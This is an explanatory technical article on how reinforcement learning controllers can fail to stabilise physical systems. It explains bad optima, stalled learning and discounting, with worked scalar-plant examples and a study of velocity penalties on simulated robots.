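# Why reinforcement learning controllers can fail to stabilise systems when the reward is poorly specified

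## Stability, reward and three ways a trained controller can fail

Control theory studies how to steer physical systems, such as an aircraft or a chemical reactor, by measuring their behaviour and acting on the measurements. The controller is the device or program that chooses the actions. Engineers usually require first that it stabilise the system, which means bringing the system's state to a target and keeping it there. Reinforcement learning (RL) finds a controller by trial and error. The designer assigns a number, called the reward, to each step, and an algorithm adjusts the controller in ways that seem to raise the expected sum of rewards.

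A high total reward and a stable system often go together, but the first doesn't guarantee the second. In *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control*, Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues (2026) trace both reinforcement learning (RL) and control to dynamic programming, a method that breaks a long decision problem into one-step problems. RL research then became almost synonymous with the search for optimal behaviour, while control engineers historically treated optimality as secondary to stability. The standard RL objective has no term for stability, so a designer who wants it has to build it into the rewards, and even then the controller may destabilise the system during learning.

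### Stability, on a pendulum

In a simple example, a controller must balance a rigid pendulum upright using a motor at its pivot. The pendulum and its motor are the *plant*, which is the system to be controlled, without its controller. The state consists of the pendulum's angle and angular velocity, and the action is the motor's torque. A *policy* maps each state to an action (or to a probability for each action), and is the RL word for a controller here. The plant and policy running together form the *closed loop*.

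An *equilibrium* is a state that the closed loop stays in if it starts exactly there. If f(s, a) is the state that follows state s after action a, then s* is an equilibrium under the policy π when f(s*, π(s*)) = s*. With the motor off, the pendulum has two equilibria, one hanging straight down and one standing exactly upright, though a slight disturbance makes it fall from the upright one.

An equilibrium is *stable* if, for any chosen distance, trajectories that start close enough to the equilibrium always stay within that distance of it. It is *asymptotically stable* if nearby states also converge to it. A hanging pendulum without friction is stable but not asymptotically stable, because a small push leaves it swinging forever with the same small amplitude. Friction makes it asymptotically stable. *Underactuated Robotics*, Russ Tedrake's MIT course notes, points out that convergence alone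 does not guarantee stability. For example, a policy could respond to every nudge away from upright by swinging the pendulum through a full turn and then stopping it at the top. Every trajectory would end at the target, but even the smallest nudge would send the pendulum far from it on the way.

Real controllers often cannot bring the state exactly to the target and keep it there, because plants are noisy and a digital controller measures the state only at intervals, holding its action constant in between. For this setting, *A framework for online, stabilizing reinforcement learning* (Yaremenko, Malaniya and Osinenko, 2022) uses *practical stability*: the state remains bounded, enters a small region around the target within a time that depends on its starting distance, and stays in that region, though it need not reach the target itself. A pendulum that keeps moving slightly but stays within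 half a degree of upright is practically stable, which is enough for most purposes.

Whether a policy stabilises a system can depend on where the motion starts. The *region of attraction* of an equilibrium is the set of starting states from which the closed loop converges to it. If the motor is weak, a simple policy for balancing a pendulum may have a region of attraction only a few degrees wide. Further out, gravity exerts more torque than the motor can produce, so the pendulum falls.

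Checking stability by simulating every starting state is impossible, so control theorists look for a *Lyapunov function*, a function of the state that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and falls along every closed-loop trajectory. The idea is modelled on energy. For a hanging pendulum with mass m, length l, angle θ from the bottom and angular velocity ω, the energy is ½ml²ω² + mgl(1 − cos θ). It is zero only at rest at the bottom (counting full turns as the same angle), and friction reduces it whenever the pendulum moves. The pendulum stops for an instant at the top of each swing, so the energy never rises but does not fall at every moment. A function that never rises is enough to prove stability, and one that strictly decreases away from the target also proves convergence. Vernade and colleagues stress that no general method produces such a function for an arbitrary plant.

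### Reward, return and value

In RL the designer assigns a *reward* r(s, a) to taking action a in state s. Control engineers more often write a *stage cost*, which is a reward with the sign reversed. The *return* is the sum of rewards over a run, usually discounted:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The *discount factor* γ, a number from 0 to 1, sets how much future rewards matter. A reward k steps ahead is multiplied by γᵏ, so at γ = 0.99 a reward 100 steps ahead counts for about 37% of its original value. Discounting also keeps an infinite sum of bounded rewards finite.

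The *value function* V(s) of a policy is the expected return from state s when that policy picks all the actions. It satisfies the *Bellman equation*, which for a deterministic plant and policy reads

V(s) = r(s, π(s)) + γV(s′),

where s′ is the next state. The value of a state is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of wherever the plant goes next. With randomness, the right-hand side becomes an average. The variant Q(s, a) is the expected return when the first action is a and the policy takes over from there.

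### A plant small enough to solve by hand

The pendulum is awkward to calculate with. A plant whose state is a single number x, with target x = 0, already shows most of what can go wrong:

next x = 2x + u, with stage cost x² + u².

The cost penalises control effort and distance from the target. With no control (u = 0), x doubles at every step. The policy u = −kx makes the next value of x equal to (2 − k)x. x therefore shrinks to zero exactly when −1 < 2 − k < 1, or equivalently when 1 < k < 3.

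The cost at each step is (1 + k²)x², and each step multiplies x² by (2 − k)². For a stabilising gain, the undiscounted total cost is therefore a geometric series with the sum (1 + k²)x²/(1 − (2 − k)²).

| Gain k | Multiplier 2 − k | Behaviour of x | Total cost from x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | doubles each step | infinite |
| 1 | 1 | stays where it is | infinite |
| 1.1 | 0.9 | shrinks slowly | 11.6 |
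| 1.618 | 0.382 | shrinks fast | 4.24 |
| 2 | 0 | reaches 0 in one step | 5 |
| 2.5 | −0.5 | shrinks, switching sign | 9.67 |
| 3 | −1 | flips sign for ever | infinite |

The best gain is about 1.618, with a total cost of 4.236x². This is the smallest case of the *linear quadratic regulator*, the standard optimal-control problem with linear dynamics and quadratic costs. Vernade and colleagues explain that the optimal total cost for this problem is also a Lyapunov function. Here, one step under the best gain reduces the remaining cost from 4.236x² to 0.618x², a fall of 3.618x². The stage cost of that step is x² + (1.618x)², which is also 3.618x². Because the remaining cost falls by exactly the stage cost at each step, it keeps falling as long as x is not zero.

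In this favourable case, minimising the total cost also stabilises the system. This requires a stage cost that reflects every unstable motion (a property called detectability), a sum without heavy discounting, and a policy that is actually optimal.

### How the algorithms adjust a policy

*Policy-gradient* methods change the policy's parameters in the estimated direction of higher return. Suppose the policy for the scalar plant draws u at random from a bell curve centred on −kx. The algorithm runs the policy and estimates each action's *advantage*, which is how much better the outcome was than the average from that state. It then makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If x is positive and the actions that pushed harder than −kx did well, k goes up. Too large a step can wreck the policy. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), introduced by Schulman, Wolski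 and colleagues (2017) in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, uses clipping to remove the incentive to move an action's probability outside a band around its old value, typically 20% either way. On seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result 1, the method averaged 0.82 with clipping. Without any limit it averaged −0.39, because on one task training left the policy far worse than random.

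*Actor-critic* methods add a learned estimate of Q, the critic, which guides updates to the policy, the actor. (PPO also learns a value function, which it uses to compute advantages, so the two families overlap.) After each step, the algorithm moves the critic towards the right-hand side of the Bellman equation, r + γQ(s′, a′), using the critic's own current estimate for Q(s′, a′). It then moves the actor towards actions that the critic rates more highly. These methods need fewer trials because the critic can learn from stored experience, but the critic's errors also affect the policy. *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger, 2018) showed that the actor tends to find actions the critic overrates, and that the next update can then reinforce them. The paper's algorithm, TD3, trains two critics, takes the lower estimate, and updates the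 actor less often than the critics. Soft actor-critic (SAC), from *Soft Actor-Critic* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018), encourages exploration by adding a bonus for randomness in the policy. More recently, *HypEMBER* (2026), a paper on robust control of families of dynamical systems, describes TD3 and gives the same warning that critic errors can propagate to the policy.

### Two things that can converge

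Papers in this area use "stable" and "converge" to describe either training or the behaviour of the controlled system, and the two are easily confused. When Haarnoja and colleagues call SAC "very stable", they mean that training runs with different random seeds end with similar performance. Their convergence theorem shows that, in an idealised version of the algorithm with finitely many actions, repeated updates approach the policy in the chosen class that scores best on reward plus the randomness bonus. A control engineer who calls a closed loop stable is describing the state of the plant.

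On the scalar plant, whether training converges is separate from whether the controller stabilises x. Training may settle at k = 0.9, with a flat learning curve and the same result from every seed, while x grows by 10% a step. Or k may keep drifting between 1.4 and 1.8 from one update to the next, even though every policy along the way brings x to zero. Random actions also prevent x from settling exactly on the target. At k = 1.618, action noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 keeps x fluctuating around the target with a standard deviation of about 0.11, however well the learning has converged.

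### Three failures

A controller can fail because of a **bad optimum**, meaning that the best policy under the reward does not stabilise the plant. If the stage cost includes only u² and not x², the optimal policy is to do nothing, which has a total cost of zero while x keeps doubling. *A Test-Function Approach to Incremental Stability* (2025) gives a less obvious example, in which a reward of the form vᵀx, linear in the state, can certify something like stability only along the direction v. Heavy discounting can also produce a bad optimum, even with the full cost x² + u². In these cases the algorithm may correctly maximise the specified objective, so a better algorithm would only reach the same policy sooner.

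**Stalled learning.** Training may fail to reach the best policy even when that policy stabilises the plant. With the cost x² + u², every gain of 1 or less has an infinite undiscounted cost, so there is no slope between k = 0 and k = 0.9 for training to follow. Shorter runs restore the slope, but the costs can be so large that gradient estimates are hard to use. Over 50 steps from x = 1, the policy k = 0 costs about 4 × 10²⁹. Suppose the designer therefore caps the stage cost at 10. The 50-step cost is then 485 at k = 0 and 480 at k = 0.5, against 4.24 at the best gain. Moving halfway to the edge of stability lowers the cost by only 1%, which noise can easily hide. Vernade and colleagues also note that common actor-critic updates follow biased gradients, and that these can diverge or settle on suboptimal policies.

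**Unstable near-optimum.** This failure is the hardest to notice, because the learning curve looks excellent. The *optimality gap*, the difference in value between a given policy and the best one, can be tiny while the closed loop is unstable. For example, a policy might use the best gain everywhere except within 0.001 of the target, where it outputs zero. Inside that band, x doubles until it leaves, and the policy then pulls it back in, repeatedly. The equilibrium is unstable by definition, yet over 50 steps from x = 1 the total penalty rises by less than 0.02%. One can fairly object that this policy is still practically stable and that the flaw would not justify discarding a robot.

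In a second example, the stage cost is still capped at 10, but the policy outputs zero whenever |x| > 2. One in 10,000 training runs starts at x = 3 and diverges without limit, while the rest start at x = 1. The diverging runs add at most 0.05 to an average cost of about 4.24. This increase of roughly 1% would look like ordinary training noise and hide the divergence.

Neural-network policies can fail to stabilise a system because they are never exactly optimal. Yaremenko and colleagues observe that the optimal policy keeps the system stable, but a policy derived from an approximate cost estimate generally has no such guarantee. *Reinforcement Learning for Control with Probabilistic Stability Guarantee* (2026) similarly notes that learning-theory results for finite amounts of data typically bound the discounted sum of rewards but do not address the stability of the closed loop.

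### Why the remedies differ

If the optimal policy for a reward does not stabilise the system, more data and longer training will not help and can make things worse, because they bring the learned policy closer to that optimum. The designer has to change the reward or the discount factor. One option is to build the cost around a control Lyapunov function, a positive function of the state that some available action can always decrease. *Stability of Control Lyapunov Function Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that for one such cost the optimal controller drives the state to the target exponentially fast. The theorem does not guarantee that training will find that controller.

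Stalled learning calls for nearly the opposite treatment. The reward's maximum is already in the right place, and a designer who rewrites the reward to speed up learning may move the maximum somewhere bad. The designer instead needs to change the starting policy, the exploration, or how much information each run gives about which way to adjust the policy. Starting the scalar plant at k = 1.1 instead of 0 would remove most of the difficulty, although this assumes that someone already has a stabilising controller.

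Neither cure is sufficient for an unstable near-optimum, because the reward may be sound and the learning nearly perfect. Stability then needs a guarantee that does not depend on the score. One can try to prove how small the optimality gap must be before stability follows, check the trained policy with a Lyapunov function, or restrict training to stabilising policies. *React to Surprises* (2025) takes the third approach, with the stated aim of decoupling stability from the reward, the training data and the optimisation algorithm. If the scalar plant is restricted to gains between 1 and 3, even the faulty stage cost u², which was useless without the restriction, gives a stable controller. Its minimum is now at k = 1.5, which halves x at every step. The drawback is that a restricted class may exclude the best controller. Tedrake (2024) remarks in his course notes that in many cases any controller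 guaranteed to do the task would be satisfactory, and in those cases the drawback is minor.

One can often identify the failure by comparing the trained policy with a controller known to stabilise the plant, even a clumsy one, using the same reward and the same runs. On the scalar plant, k = 2 is sufficient, with a cost of 5 from x = 1. If the trained policy lets x diverge and scores worse than this controller, the reward ranks the two correctly and the learning is at fault. If it lets x diverge but scores better, the next step is to compare it with the best stabilising controller available. An unstable policy that still scores better suggests a bad optimum, while one that scores slightly worse suggests an unstable near-optimum.

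## Which errors the reward has to measure

Leaving a growing error out of the reward is the simplest way to make the optimal policy one that fails to stabilise the system. But designers rarely include every component of the state in the reward, and often they don't need to. For example, the optimal policy can still balance a pendulum when the reward omits its angular velocity. For linear plants, control theory gives an exact condition for when an omission is harmless.

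### Detectability and Kalman's theorem

A linear plant with several state variables follows

next x = Ax + Bu,

where x and u are now lists of numbers and A and B are matrices. Let the stage cost be |Cx|² + uᵀRu. The matrix C picks out the errors that the designer wants to penalise, and R puts a positive price on every nonzero input. The plant is *stabilisable* if some linear policy u = −Kx brings every starting state to zero. The cost is *detectable* if, with the inputs at zero, the only motions that keep Cx at zero forever are ones that die out by themselves. Any motion that persists or grows must then add to the cost sooner or later.

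The eigenvectors of A give a quick test for detectability. An eigenvector is a direction that the uncontrolled plant only rescales, by a factor called the eigenvalue. The cost is not detectable if C maps to zero any eigenvector whose eigenvalue has magnitude 1 or more.

Rudolf Kalman proved in 1960 that the policy with the lowest undiscounted cost over an infinite run makes the closed loop asymptotically stable if two conditions hold. The inputs must be able to drive any state to zero (controllability), and no nonzero state may leave the penalised errors at zero forever (observability). *Kalman on dynamics and control* (Bernhard and Deschamps, 2017) restates the theorem and adds that the weaker conditions of stabilisability and detectability are enough.

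Kalman did not assume that an optimal policy would stabilise the system. In a lecture from the same year, published as *The Theory of Optimal Control and the Calculus of Variations*, he derived the optimal policy for a cost on selected combinations of the state variables, then noted that the stability of the resulting motions raised further difficulties.

Hager and Horowitz prove the discrete-time version of this result in *Convergence and Stability Properties of the Discrete Riccati Operator Equation*. Since the plant is stabilisable, some policy shrinks the state geometrically and has a finite total cost, so the optimal cost is also finite. Each step under the optimal policy lowers the remaining cost by the stage cost, as on the scalar plant next x = 2x + u. The remaining cost can never go below zero, so the stage costs add up to a finite number and tend to zero, and so do the inputs and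 the penalised errors.

The proof needs detectability to handle the errors that the cost leaves out. Hager and Horowitz state detectability as an inequality. If a state does not shrink by a certain factor over a fixed number of uncontrolled steps, it must produce a cost at least proportional to its squared size within another fixed number of steps. A state that stayed large while the inputs faded would therefore keep adding to the cost, which contradicts the finite total.

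### An error that grows at no cost

The following plant has two coordinates, each with its own input:

next x₁ = 2x₁ + u₁
next x₂ = ½x₂ + u₂
stage cost = x₂² + u₁² + u₂²

The plant is stabilisable, since u₁ = −2x₁ brings x₁ to zero in one step. But it is not detectable through the cost, because x₁ doubles at every step without control and the cost does not include it.

The two halves do not interact, so one can solve them separately. The first is the scalar plant with a cost on u alone, where the optimal input is zero. In the second, the optimal gain is about 0.27, which multiplies x₂ by 0.23 at each step instead of 0.5. From a start at x₁ = x₂ = 1, the combined policy has a total cost of 1.13. After 20 steps, x₂ is practically zero and x₁ has reached 1,048,576.

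A designer who looked only at the return and x₂ would think the controller was working well. Stabilising x₁ as well requires an input that the reward penalises. The lowest-cost controller that does this uses u₁ = −1.5x₁ and raises the total cost from 1.13 to 4.13, so a perfect learning algorithm would not select it.

Now add a term wx₁² to the cost, with any weight w above zero. Leaving x₁ alone now costs w(1 + 4 + 16 + …), which is infinite however small w is, while stabilising x₁ costs a finite amount. The optimal cost for the first coordinate is px₁², where p is the positive solution of

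p² − (3 + w)p − w = 0,

and the best gain is 2p/(1 + p). With w = 1 the gain is the familiar 1.618, and with w = 100 it is 1.98. With w at one millionth, it is still 1.50. The best gain therefore jumps from 0 to about 1.5 as soon as the weight is positive.

When w is exactly zero, the equation becomes p² − 3p = 0. Its solutions are p = 0, the cost of doing nothing, and p = 3, the lowest cost of any stabilising controller. This equation is the one-coordinate case of the *Riccati equation*, which is the Bellman equation for a linear plant with quadratic costs. Hager and Horowitz prove that stabilisability and detectability together are necessary and sufficient for the Riccati equation to have a single non-negative solution that also gives a stable closed loop and is the limit of the finite-run solutions.

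The weight can be this small only because the run is infinite and undiscounted. Training runs end. With w at one millionth and x₁ starting at 1, doing nothing for 10 steps costs 0.35, against about 3 for the stabilising gain. After 12 steps doing nothing costs 5.6, and the order has reversed. So a designer who adds a very small weight as a safeguard also needs runs long enough for the error to become expensive. (Discounting can undo the guarantee even in an infinite run.)

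Detectability allows the cost to omit some errors. Suppose the cost includes x₁² and both inputs but leaves out x₂². The optimal policy stabilises x₁ and does nothing about x₂, which halves at every step anyway, so the closed loop is stable. But the optimal cost, 4.236x₁², is no longer a Lyapunov function, because it is zero whenever x₁ is zero, even if x₂ is not.

The cost can also omit an error that later affects one it includes. Velocity is the usual example, because a mass cannot stay at the target position while its velocity is nonzero. A cost on position alone therefore penalises any lasting motion. Many robotics rewards also penalise velocity, but the linear theory suggests that this may be unnecessary.

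### Position rewards without velocity penalties

Zhang, Wang and Gao (2026), in *Sufficiency of Zeroth-Order Reward Shaping for Policy Gradient in Stabilization Control*, tested this on simulated robots. They wrote each reward as

r = r₀(q) − βe(v),

where q is the configuration (positions and angles), v the velocity, and e(v) a sum of squared speeds. The weight β sets the size of the velocity penalty. For a two-link pendulum, r₀ is 1 − 3[(1 − cos θ₁) + (1 − cos θ₂)], with both angles measured from upright. It equals 1 when both links stand upright and −11 when both hang down.

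At first sight, such a reward gives the learner no reason to brake. A pendulum passing through upright at high speed earns the same immediate reward as one at rest there. Zhang and colleagues show where the reason comes from by writing out the advantage of each action. With β = 0, the expected return after action a is

Q(q, v, a) = r₀(q) + γ E[V(q′, v′)],

where q′ and v′ are the next configuration and velocity. The value V(q, v) is the average of Q over the policy's actions. The immediate reward r₀(q) is the same for every action, so it cancels when one subtracts V from Q. What remains is γ times the difference between the expected next value after action a and the average expected next value. The value depends on velocity even though the reward doesn't, because velocity determines where the system goes next. An action that prevents an overshoot leads to better future positions and so has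 a positive advantage.

Their paper works this out for a mass on a line with position q and velocity v. At each step, q becomes q + v and v becomes v + a, where a is the action, and the reward is −q². An action changes the velocity after one step and the position after two, and the best action is a = −q − 2v. At q = 1 and v = 0, this gives −1, which starts the mass moving towards the target at q = 0. If the mass is at the same position but already moving towards the target with v = −1, the best action is +1, which stops it there. The immediate reward is −1 in both cases.

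A penalty on the current velocity would cancel in the same way as a position reward, because it is also the same for every action. In practice, an action affects the velocity penalty one step sooner than it affects the position reward.

### Does a position reward favour staying at the target?

Zhang and colleagues also argue more directly that position rewards favour stopping. They compare two trajectories that differ only during some set of time steps, when one stays within a distance δ of the target and the other is further away. If r₀ has its only maximum at the target and falls by at least some fixed amount outside that distance, the first trajectory has the higher return. Shifting probability from the second to the first then raises the policy's expected return.

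The inequality is correct, but a real system may be unable to follow the trajectories it compares. A mass driven by a motor with limited force must start braking before it reaches the target to stop there, so it arrives later than a mass that keeps accelerating. The argument assumes the same approach in both cases, so it cannot show whether a longer stay at the target makes up for a slower approach.

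Suppose the reward is about 1 near the target and about 0 elsewhere. A slow policy takes 10 steps to reach the target and then stays there. A fast policy passes through the target at steps 5 and 6, overshoots, and returns for two steps in every twelve. Over the first 100 steps, the slow policy collects about 90 and the fast one about 16. Over the first 10 steps, the slow policy collects almost nothing and the fast one about 2. The slow policy collects more in a long enough run because it loses reward only during its approach, while the fast one loses reward every time it overshoots. In a short run, or with heavy discounting, the fast policy can have the higher return.

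The worked example of the mass on a line does not settle this either, because it allows forces of any size, so the mass can arrive early and still stop. The experiments are better evidence. They used runs of 600 steps and a discount factor of 0.99, which favour staying at the target.

### The velocity-penalty sweep

Zhang and colleagues trained policies with PPO on seven tasks in Isaac Lab, a robotics simulator, using five random seeds per setting. Every policy in this comparison observed both position and velocity. The team then ran each trained policy without random exploration from 128 starting conditions or targets (640 for the humanoid). A run counted as a success if its position error and speed were both within set limits at any moment. For the pendulums, every link had to be within 0.15 radians of upright and turning at less than 0.5 radians per second. The team also recorded the longest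 uninterrupted stay within the limits.

With no velocity penalty at all, the results were:

| Task | What the position reward measures | Success rate | Average longest stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot (two links, motor at the middle joint) | both link angles | 1.00 | 8.13 s |
| Pendubot (two links, motor at the fixed joint) | both link angles | 0.973 | 7.00 s |
| Cartpole | pole angle | 1.00 | 7.81 s |
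| Double cart pendulum | both link angles | 1.00 | 8.88 s |
| Quadcopter | position and orientation | 0.894 | 10.09 s |
| Franka (seven-joint arm) | hand position and joint posture | 0.870 | 14.86 s |
| Humanoid | horizontal position and standing posture | 0.997 | 6.74 s |

The policies learned to brake. Staying within a tolerance for several seconds is evidence of practical stability over the length of a run, but it does not establish asymptotic stability. The Franka and quadcopter policies also failed to reach the limits in more than a tenth of runs.

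Large velocity penalties greatly worsened performance. At the largest weight tested, the acrobot and the double cart pendulum never succeeded. The average stay fell from 14.86 to 1.46 seconds for the Franka arm and from 6.74 to 0.089 seconds for the humanoid.

Zhang and colleagues attribute much of this to the critic. Squared speed has no upper limit, so a few very fast motions during exploration produce enormous negative returns, which dominate the critic's training. They tested this by capping the squared-speed term at 4. In one pendubot run with β = 1, the cap raised the average stay from 0.018 to 5.72 seconds and cut the critic's mean squared error from about 26 million to about 1,000. In a Franka run, the average stay rose from 0.008 to 9.46 seconds. The wider sweep over five seeds also showed large gains from the cap. The matching pendubot and Franka runs with no velocity penalty did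 better still, at 6.87 and 14.58 seconds.

The cap changes the objective as well as the size of the critic's errors, so this experiment does not show which of the two caused the failure. For the pendubot, hanging motionless earns only 12 less reward per step than standing upright. With β = 1, any step with a squared speed above 12 is penalised by more than that difference, and a swing-up may need many such steps. The best policy under the uncapped reward might therefore be to stay down, in which case the controller failed because of a bad optimum rather than stalled learning. Scoring the successful β = 0 policy under the β = 1 reward would help to distinguish these two explanations.

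Zhang and colleagues trace the use of velocity penalties partly to trajectory optimisation, which uses a known model to compute a single sequence of states and actions, with no policy. They optimised 600-step trajectories for the acrobot and the pendubot with IPOPT, a standard numerical solver. Without a velocity term, the acrobot stayed at the target for an average of 1.41 seconds. Moderate weights raised this to between 3.2 and 3.4 seconds, and large ones brought it close to zero. The pendubot hardly stayed at the target without the term and stayed longest, 3.8 seconds, with the velocity weight β near 2. Its time there also fell sharply at large weights.

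Zhang and colleagues' explanation is that the solver relies on the curvature of the objective. Without a velocity term, the objective is flat in some directions, and the solver's corrections for this can distort its steps. PPO doesn't use that curvature, so it doesn't need the term for this purpose. The measurements are more convincing than the explanation, because the laws of motion tie each velocity to later positions and so remove many of the flat directions. Zhang and colleagues also go too far in calling the velocity term required for trajectory optimisation, since the acrobot managed 1.41 seconds without it.

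### Motions that leave the reward unchanged

A position reward can replace a velocity penalty only if lasting motion changes some position that the reward includes. Zhang and colleagues tested this on the Franka arm with two rewards. The arm has seven joints, but six numbers are enough to specify the position and orientation of its hand, so it can generally swing its elbow while the hand stays still. The Full reward included a target for the joint posture, while the Partial reward included only the position and orientation of the hand. The policies observed all joint positions and velocities in both cases.

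With no velocity penalty, the Partial policies still brought the hand to the right pose, but the arm kept moving. Joint speed was within the limit at only 8.8% of time steps, compared with 75.9% under the Full reward. The two-coordinate plant had the same fault, except that x₁ grew without bound, while the elbow drifts. Adding a very small velocity penalty (β = 0.001) fixed the problem, raising the share of time steps within the speed limit to 77.5% and the average stay to 15.13 seconds. The penalty makes the elbow stop but does not determine where, so if the task requires a particular posture, the reward has to include that posture.

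Zhang and colleagues conclude that the reward must cover every configuration coordinate relevant to the goal. This is a sensible design rule, but detectability requires less. One example is a frictionless cart carrying a nearly upright pole, with a reward that penalises the motor's force. Also penalising only the cart's position is enough for detectability, because a leaning pole pushes the cart sideways, so the cart can stay still with the motor off only if the pole is exactly upright. Penalising only the pole's angle instead is not enough, because the cart can roll at constant speed with the pole balanced. Detectability does not establish whether a learner could make good use of the position penalty.

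The cartpole reward in the sweep included the pole's angle but not the cart's position. The reported success rate of 1.00 does not show that the cart came to rest, because the test allowed speeds up to 0.5 metres per second and set no limit on position. A cart rolling at 0.4 metres per second would pass, and would cover about 3 metres in the average stay of 7.81 seconds. The same gap exists for the double cart pendulum. This is not a failure if the designer only wants the pole upright, but a cart that kept rolling would eventually reach the end of a real track.

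### What the policy has to observe

Leaving velocity out of the reward is different from leaving it out of the policy's input. In the example of the mass on a line, the best action at q = 1 was −1 or +1 depending on the velocity, but a policy that observes only position has to choose the same action whatever the velocity.

Zhang and colleagues prove a general version of this for mechanical systems. Their theorem assumes that some policy with access to both position and velocity can stabilise the target, and that neither friction nor anything else outside the policy damps the motion near the target. Under these assumptions, no smooth policy that acts only on the current position can make the target asymptotically stable, however many motors the system has.

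Without friction, a force that depends only on position cannot make the target asymptotically stable. Suppose we plot a small cloud of starting states, with position on one axis and momentum on the other. The force can stretch or bend the cloud, but it cannot change the cloud's area (or its volume, when there are more coordinates). If the target were asymptotically stable, there would be a Lyapunov function, and trajectories would cross one of its small level sets inwards at every point. The flow would then compress the region inside, which is impossible if it preserves volume. For example, a frictionless mass pulled towards the target by a spring-like force oscillates forever with the same amplitude.

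The outcome can be worse when actions change only at fixed intervals. If the mass on a line follows a = −kq with a positive k, each step multiplies the size of its oscillation by √(1 + k), so even k = 0.1 makes the oscillation grow by about 5% per step.

Training without velocity observations gave results in line with the theorem, even though it used the same rewards, which had no velocity penalty. The pendubot's average stay fell from 7.00 to 0.0002 seconds, and the quadcopter never succeeded. The double cart pendulum still reached the success limits in 99.5% of runs, but its average stay fell from 8.88 to 0.017 seconds because its policies could swing the links up but not hold them there. Cartpole still had a success rate of 75.5%, with stays of 0.63 seconds.

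The Franka arm and the humanoid lost much less, with the arm dropping from 14.86 to 11.54 seconds and the humanoid from 6.74 to 5.28 seconds. Zhang and colleagues point out that both have damping that does not come from the learned policy. The arm has a lower-level controller that regulates its joints, and the humanoid loses energy through contact with the ground. The theorem does not apply to either system, or to policies with memory, which can estimate velocity by comparing successive positions.

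## How discounting can make the best policy unstable

Kalman's theorem concerns undiscounted costs. RL algorithms usually discount future costs, and the optimal policy can then let the state diverge even if the stage cost penalises every error. The stage costs may grow without limit, but their discounted sum is finite if the discount weights shrink fast enough, so an infinite total cost no longer rules out divergence.

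### Finite costs for diverging states

Suppose a policy multiplies x by g at every step. A quadratic stage cost then grows by a factor of g² per step, and its discounted value by a factor of γg². The discounted sum is finite when γg² < 1, which means g < 1/√γ. At γ = 0.99, x can grow by up to 0.5% per step while the sum stays finite, and over 1,000 steps that growth would make x almost 150 times larger. At γ = 0.9 the limit is 5.4% per step, and at γ = 0.25 x can almost double at each step.

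The scalar plant has next state 2x + u and stage cost x² + u². With no control (u = 0), x doubles at every step. Starting from x = 1 with discount factor γ = 0.2, this costs 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … = 5. The policy u = −2x brings x to zero in one step and costs 1 + 4 = 5. The two policies have the same discounted cost, although only the second stabilises the plant.

Perdomo, Umenberger and Simchowitz (2021), in *Stabilizing Dynamical Systems via Policy Gradient Methods*, use an equivalent formulation in which the discounted cost of a linear policy equals its undiscounted cost on a damped plant, with √γA and √γB in place of the matrices A and B. Multiplying the state at step k by γ to the power k/2 turns one problem into the other. Kalman's theorem therefore guarantees that the optimal policy stabilises the damped plant, but not necessarily the real one. At γ = 0.2, the damping multiplies A and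 B by 0.447, so a plant that doubles x at each step without control becomes one that shrinks x by 11% per step.

### The scalar plant with a discount

Let the optimal discounted cost be Px². The Bellman equation is then

Px² = minimum over u of [x² + u² + γP(2x + u)²].

Setting the derivative with respect to u to zero gives u = −2γPx/(1 + γP), so the optimal closed loop is

next x = 2x/(1 + γP).

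Substituting this input back into the Bellman equation gives

P = 1 + 4γP/(1 + γP).

| γ | P | Optimal gain k | Multiplier 2 − k | Behaviour of x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.53 | 0.27 | 1.73 | diverges |
| 0.25 | 2.56 | 0.78 | 1.22 | diverges |
| 1/3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | stays where it is |
| 0.5 | 3.56 | 1.28 | 0.72 | converges |
| 0.9 | 4.16 | 1.58 | 0.42 | converges |
| 1 | 4.24 | 1.62 | 0.38 | converges |

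The penalty on the control input applies immediately, while the benefit starts at the next step and is multiplied by γ. A smaller γ therefore makes control less worthwhile. The state converges only if γP is above 1. At the boundary, γP = 1 and the equation for P gives P = 1 + 4/2 = 3, so the critical discount factor is γ = 1/3.

This threshold rises as the controller acts more often, and it can exceed typical discount factors, which are close to the 0.99 that Zhang and colleagues used. For example, suppose x would grow by a factor of 2.7 per second without control. A controller running 100 times a second then faces roughly the plant next x = 1.01x + 0.01u. With the same stage cost, the optimal policy stabilises this plant only for γ above about 0.98. If the controller runs 1,000 times a second instead, the plant becomes next x = 1.001x + 0.001u and the threshold rises to about 0.998. At γ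 = 0.99, the optimal policy for the faster controller would let x more than double every second. The discount applies per step, so running the controller ten times faster with the same γ makes the horizon ten times shorter in seconds.

Changing the stage cost can help. On the original scalar plant, raising the weight on x² from 1 to 10 lowers the threshold from 1/3 to 1/12. But Perdomo and colleagues prove that no choice of weights is safe for every plant. Their example has two coordinates. Without control, one drops to zero in a single step and the other doubles at each step. For any positive definite cost matrices and any γ below 1/4, there is some input matrix B for which the plant is controllable but the optimal policy leaves it unstable. A designer who knows B may still find weights that work, but weights chosen without knowing the plant cannot be relied on to stabilise it.

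### Comparing the value with the stage cost

For a nonlinear plant there are usually no formulas like these, but one can still ask whether the optimal cost V falls along the closed loop. Gaitsgory, Grüne and colleagues (2017), in *Stabilization of strictly dissipative discrete time systems with discounted optimal control*, derive a condition for this from the Bellman equation. Let ℓ be the stage cost of the current step and x′ the next state under the optimal policy. Then

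V(x) = ℓ + γV(x′).

Solving for V(x′) and subtracting V(x) gives

V(x′) − V(x) = [(1 − γ)V(x) − ℓ]/γ.

The value therefore falls exactly when V(x) < ℓ/(1 − γ). The right-hand side is the discounted total if the current stage cost ℓ recurred forever, because 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). So for the value to fall, the average of future stage costs, weighted by the discount factor, must be lower than the current stage cost. If the state stayed where it was, the two sides would be equal.

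Gaitsgory and colleagues turn this into a stability theorem by assuming that V(x) is at most C times the smallest stage cost available at x, for some constant C below 1/(1 − γ). Each step then multiplies V by at most (C − 1)/(Cγ), which is less than 1, so V shrinks geometrically. Their stage cost grows with the distance from the target, and V is never smaller than the stage cost, so the state converges to the target too. If the bound fails very close to the target but holds further out, the argument can still give practical stability.

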